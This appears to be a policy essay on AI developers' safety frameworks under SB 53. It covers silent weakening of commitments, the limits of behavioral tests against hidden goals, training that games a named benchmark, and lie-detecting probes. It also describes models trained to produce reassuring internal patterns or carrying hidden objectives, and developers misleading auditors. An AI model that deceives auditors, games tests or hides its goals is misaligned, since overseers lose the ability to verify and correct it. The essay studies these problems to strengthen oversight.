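To find out whether a company has weakened a promise about mitigation, a reader would naturally start with the company's own account of what changed. Zhu tested how reliable these accounts are by tracing 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences, who was responsible, or what the company would disclose.

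For eight of the revisions, the developer published an account of the changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. These revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of them (30%) and only partly identified another 134, usually by naming the subject but not the direction of the change. Microsoft, for instance, reported "adjusting" how often it would discuss improvements to its framework, without saying that it had moved from every six months to at least every twelve. By Zhu's stricter standard, which counts both groups, 64% of the changes were "silent".

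The figure for mitigation commitments was 71%, based on 34 changes. It excludes another 35 mitigation changes because they came from xAI's four revisions, for which Zhu found no account. Readers therefore had no explanation to check for about half of the 69 material changes to mitigation commitments.

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI added a footnote about training, but none of the twelve items in the changelog for that version mentioned it. Under the footnote, if a model is below the High threshold, any model that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning it, compressing it, or training a smaller model on its outputs will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

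Each company published its new text, but readers can compare it with the old one only if they have both. Zhu had to get 14 of the 52 documents in the collection from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three known versions at all. SB 53 requires a company to keep the text it redacts, but not to keep earlier frameworks online.

The numbers also depend on judgment. When two other language models classified a sample of the changes as announced, partly announced or silent, their agreement with Zhu fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. The finding that companies are quieter about weakening a promise than strengthening one depends on how partly announced changes are counted. If they count as silent, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If they don't, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% and 30%.

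Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. This would take little effort and would have exposed the Microsoft and OpenAI changes. It would not help when a company changes its training but its framework never mentioned training.

### What tests of behavior can establish

Even if a company promised to train its models not to deceive people, and outsiders could test the finished model, those tests would still face the problem of hidden goals that Seth and Sankarapu raise. They reviewed 21 laws, standards and voluntary policies to see how widely the problem applies, and put SB 53 in their worst category. For each one, they compared the access its safety claims seem to require with the access independent testers usually get.

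Their evidence about SB 53 is weaker than their general argument. They wrongly state that the Act dropped civil penalties, and they misread it as requiring developers to show that their models have no hidden goals. The Act requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk and to summarize their assessments, which a company can do without proving anything about a model's goals. The gap they describe would exist only if a company claimed that its model had no hidden goals, or if a reader took its test results to support that claim.

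For many safety measures, testing behavior is also the right method. For example, asking a model for help with weapons and counting its refusals comes close to directly measuring whether it gives such help. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioral testing for narrow, well-defined properties. People who favor strict control of AI systems add that a developer can limit the damage a model could do whatever its goals are. In that case nobody needs to verify the goals, but the system's safety then depends on the restrictions, and a claim that training has made the model trustworthy remains unchecked.

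To check such a claim, Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot with three parts, which they illustrate with refusals:

- The developer trains a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request is one it should refuse.
- It disables parts of the model to find out which ones the refusals depend on.
- It compares the model before and after safety training, to show that the relevant internal pattern appeared during that training.

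An independent group would repeat the work on sealed hardware, so that it never held the weights, and would publish the result even if the replication failed.

The third part comes closest in these proposals to a direct check on training, but it is also among the hardest to carry out. Seth and Sankarapu think probes are practical now for models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. However, they describe the before-and-after comparison as aspirational because it needs the original model, which companies guard closely. They also admit that a developer could train a model to produce reassuring internal patterns that have little to do with how it behaves.

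### Why the method matters when a model passes

Outsiders have reason to check what a framework says about training even when tests show that a model meets its limit. Tests cover a small sample of situations, and how the model behaves in the rest depends partly on how the developer trained it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether older Claude models misbehaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its test score but not its results on separate audits of its behavior.

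Other training carried over much better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice about a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

Suppose a framework allows a company to release a model that misbehaves in fewer than 5% of the test's dilemmas. The following numbers are invented.

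| | Before safety training | After training on similar cases | After broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test named in the framework | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| A separate audit | 30% | 28% | 4% |

Both trained models pass with the same score. The first has barely changed outside the test, and a reader of the framework cannot tell which of the two the company released. The company would comply with SB 53 either way.

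A limit of this kind can even push a company toward the worse method, training on cases like the test. If a company could be fined for missing the limit but not for failing an unnamed audit, such training is a quick way to remove the legal risk. xAI's former limit on dishonesty had this weakness because it named the benchmark in advance, and tightening the limit from 50% to 5% would not have fixed that.

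A framework could address the problem and still leave the company free to change its training methods as better ones appear. The company could promise to run a second set of tests that the people doing the training had not seen, and to publish the results alongside those of the official test. It could also promise to disclose whether its training data included cases resembling the official test.

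It is uncertain how far these results apply elsewhere, because Anthropic studied its own older models, and training that generalizes well in one model may not in another. The gap also matters less when the test closely resembles the real danger. A model that refuses a varied set of test requests for help with a known pathogen will probably refuse many real ones, since the requests are similar. But no test exactly reproduces a real opportunity for a model to escape its developer's control, so the model's behavior there depends more on whether its training carries over.

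### What third-party assessment could add

Some claims about training are easy to check. An assessor with the training logs could confirm that a company ran the refusal training it described, and could sample the training examples to see whether they resembled the official test. Neither check requires a better scientific understanding of how models work. Finding out whether the training had the intended effect is harder, and depends on what the company lets the assessor use.

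Goyal and colleagues measured this dependence in November 2026. In one experiment, they trained small programs to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They varied how many conversations each detector was trained on and how much of the model's internal activity it had access to. They scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

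| What the detector had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one internal layer | 0.98 |

On average, each further layer added 0.01 or less. This suggests that an auditor may gain a lot from fairly limited access, which is encouraging for negotiations between companies and auditors. More data made up for some of the missing access, but not all of it on average.

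The detectors did far worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. They were trained on cases in which someone instructed the model to deceive. With the most data and full access to internal layers, they averaged 0.99 on new examples of that kind, but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something. That is well below the minimum of 0.95 that Seth and Sankarapu propose for unfamiliar cases. More access and more data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the detectors fit the original kind of lie too closely. An auditor's tools can therefore fail on unfamiliar cases, just as the safety training they are meant to check can.

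In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that tries to mislead its auditor. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two groups, and had the simulated developer sometimes report a classifier's answer to a different question. A detector given only the answers did no better than chance, however much data it had, while access to internal layers helped considerably. The classifiers were tiny compared with frontier models, so the exact scores mean little for those models. But the experiment shows why an auditor may need more than the outputs a company supplies.

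Goyal and colleagues did not test access to a model's weights and training data, which is the most relevant kind here. They cite an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with access to both the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while a team with only ordinary outside access did not.

Actual assessments can be much more restricted. Goyal and colleagues report that in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The researchers still found important facts, including the faked activity logs. But a company could satisfy clause (5), which does not require an audit, by describing assessments on those terms.

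Companies have good reason to limit access, since an assessor could leak trade secrets or private data. Sealed hardware and confidentiality agreements reduce that risk, and inspecting a sample of training records exposes less than handing over all of them. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit's ability to establish anything about training will depend partly on what the company has promised. An auditor comparing xAI's practice with its current framework could ask for evidence of refusal training, but OpenAI's May framework contains no promise of safety training to check.
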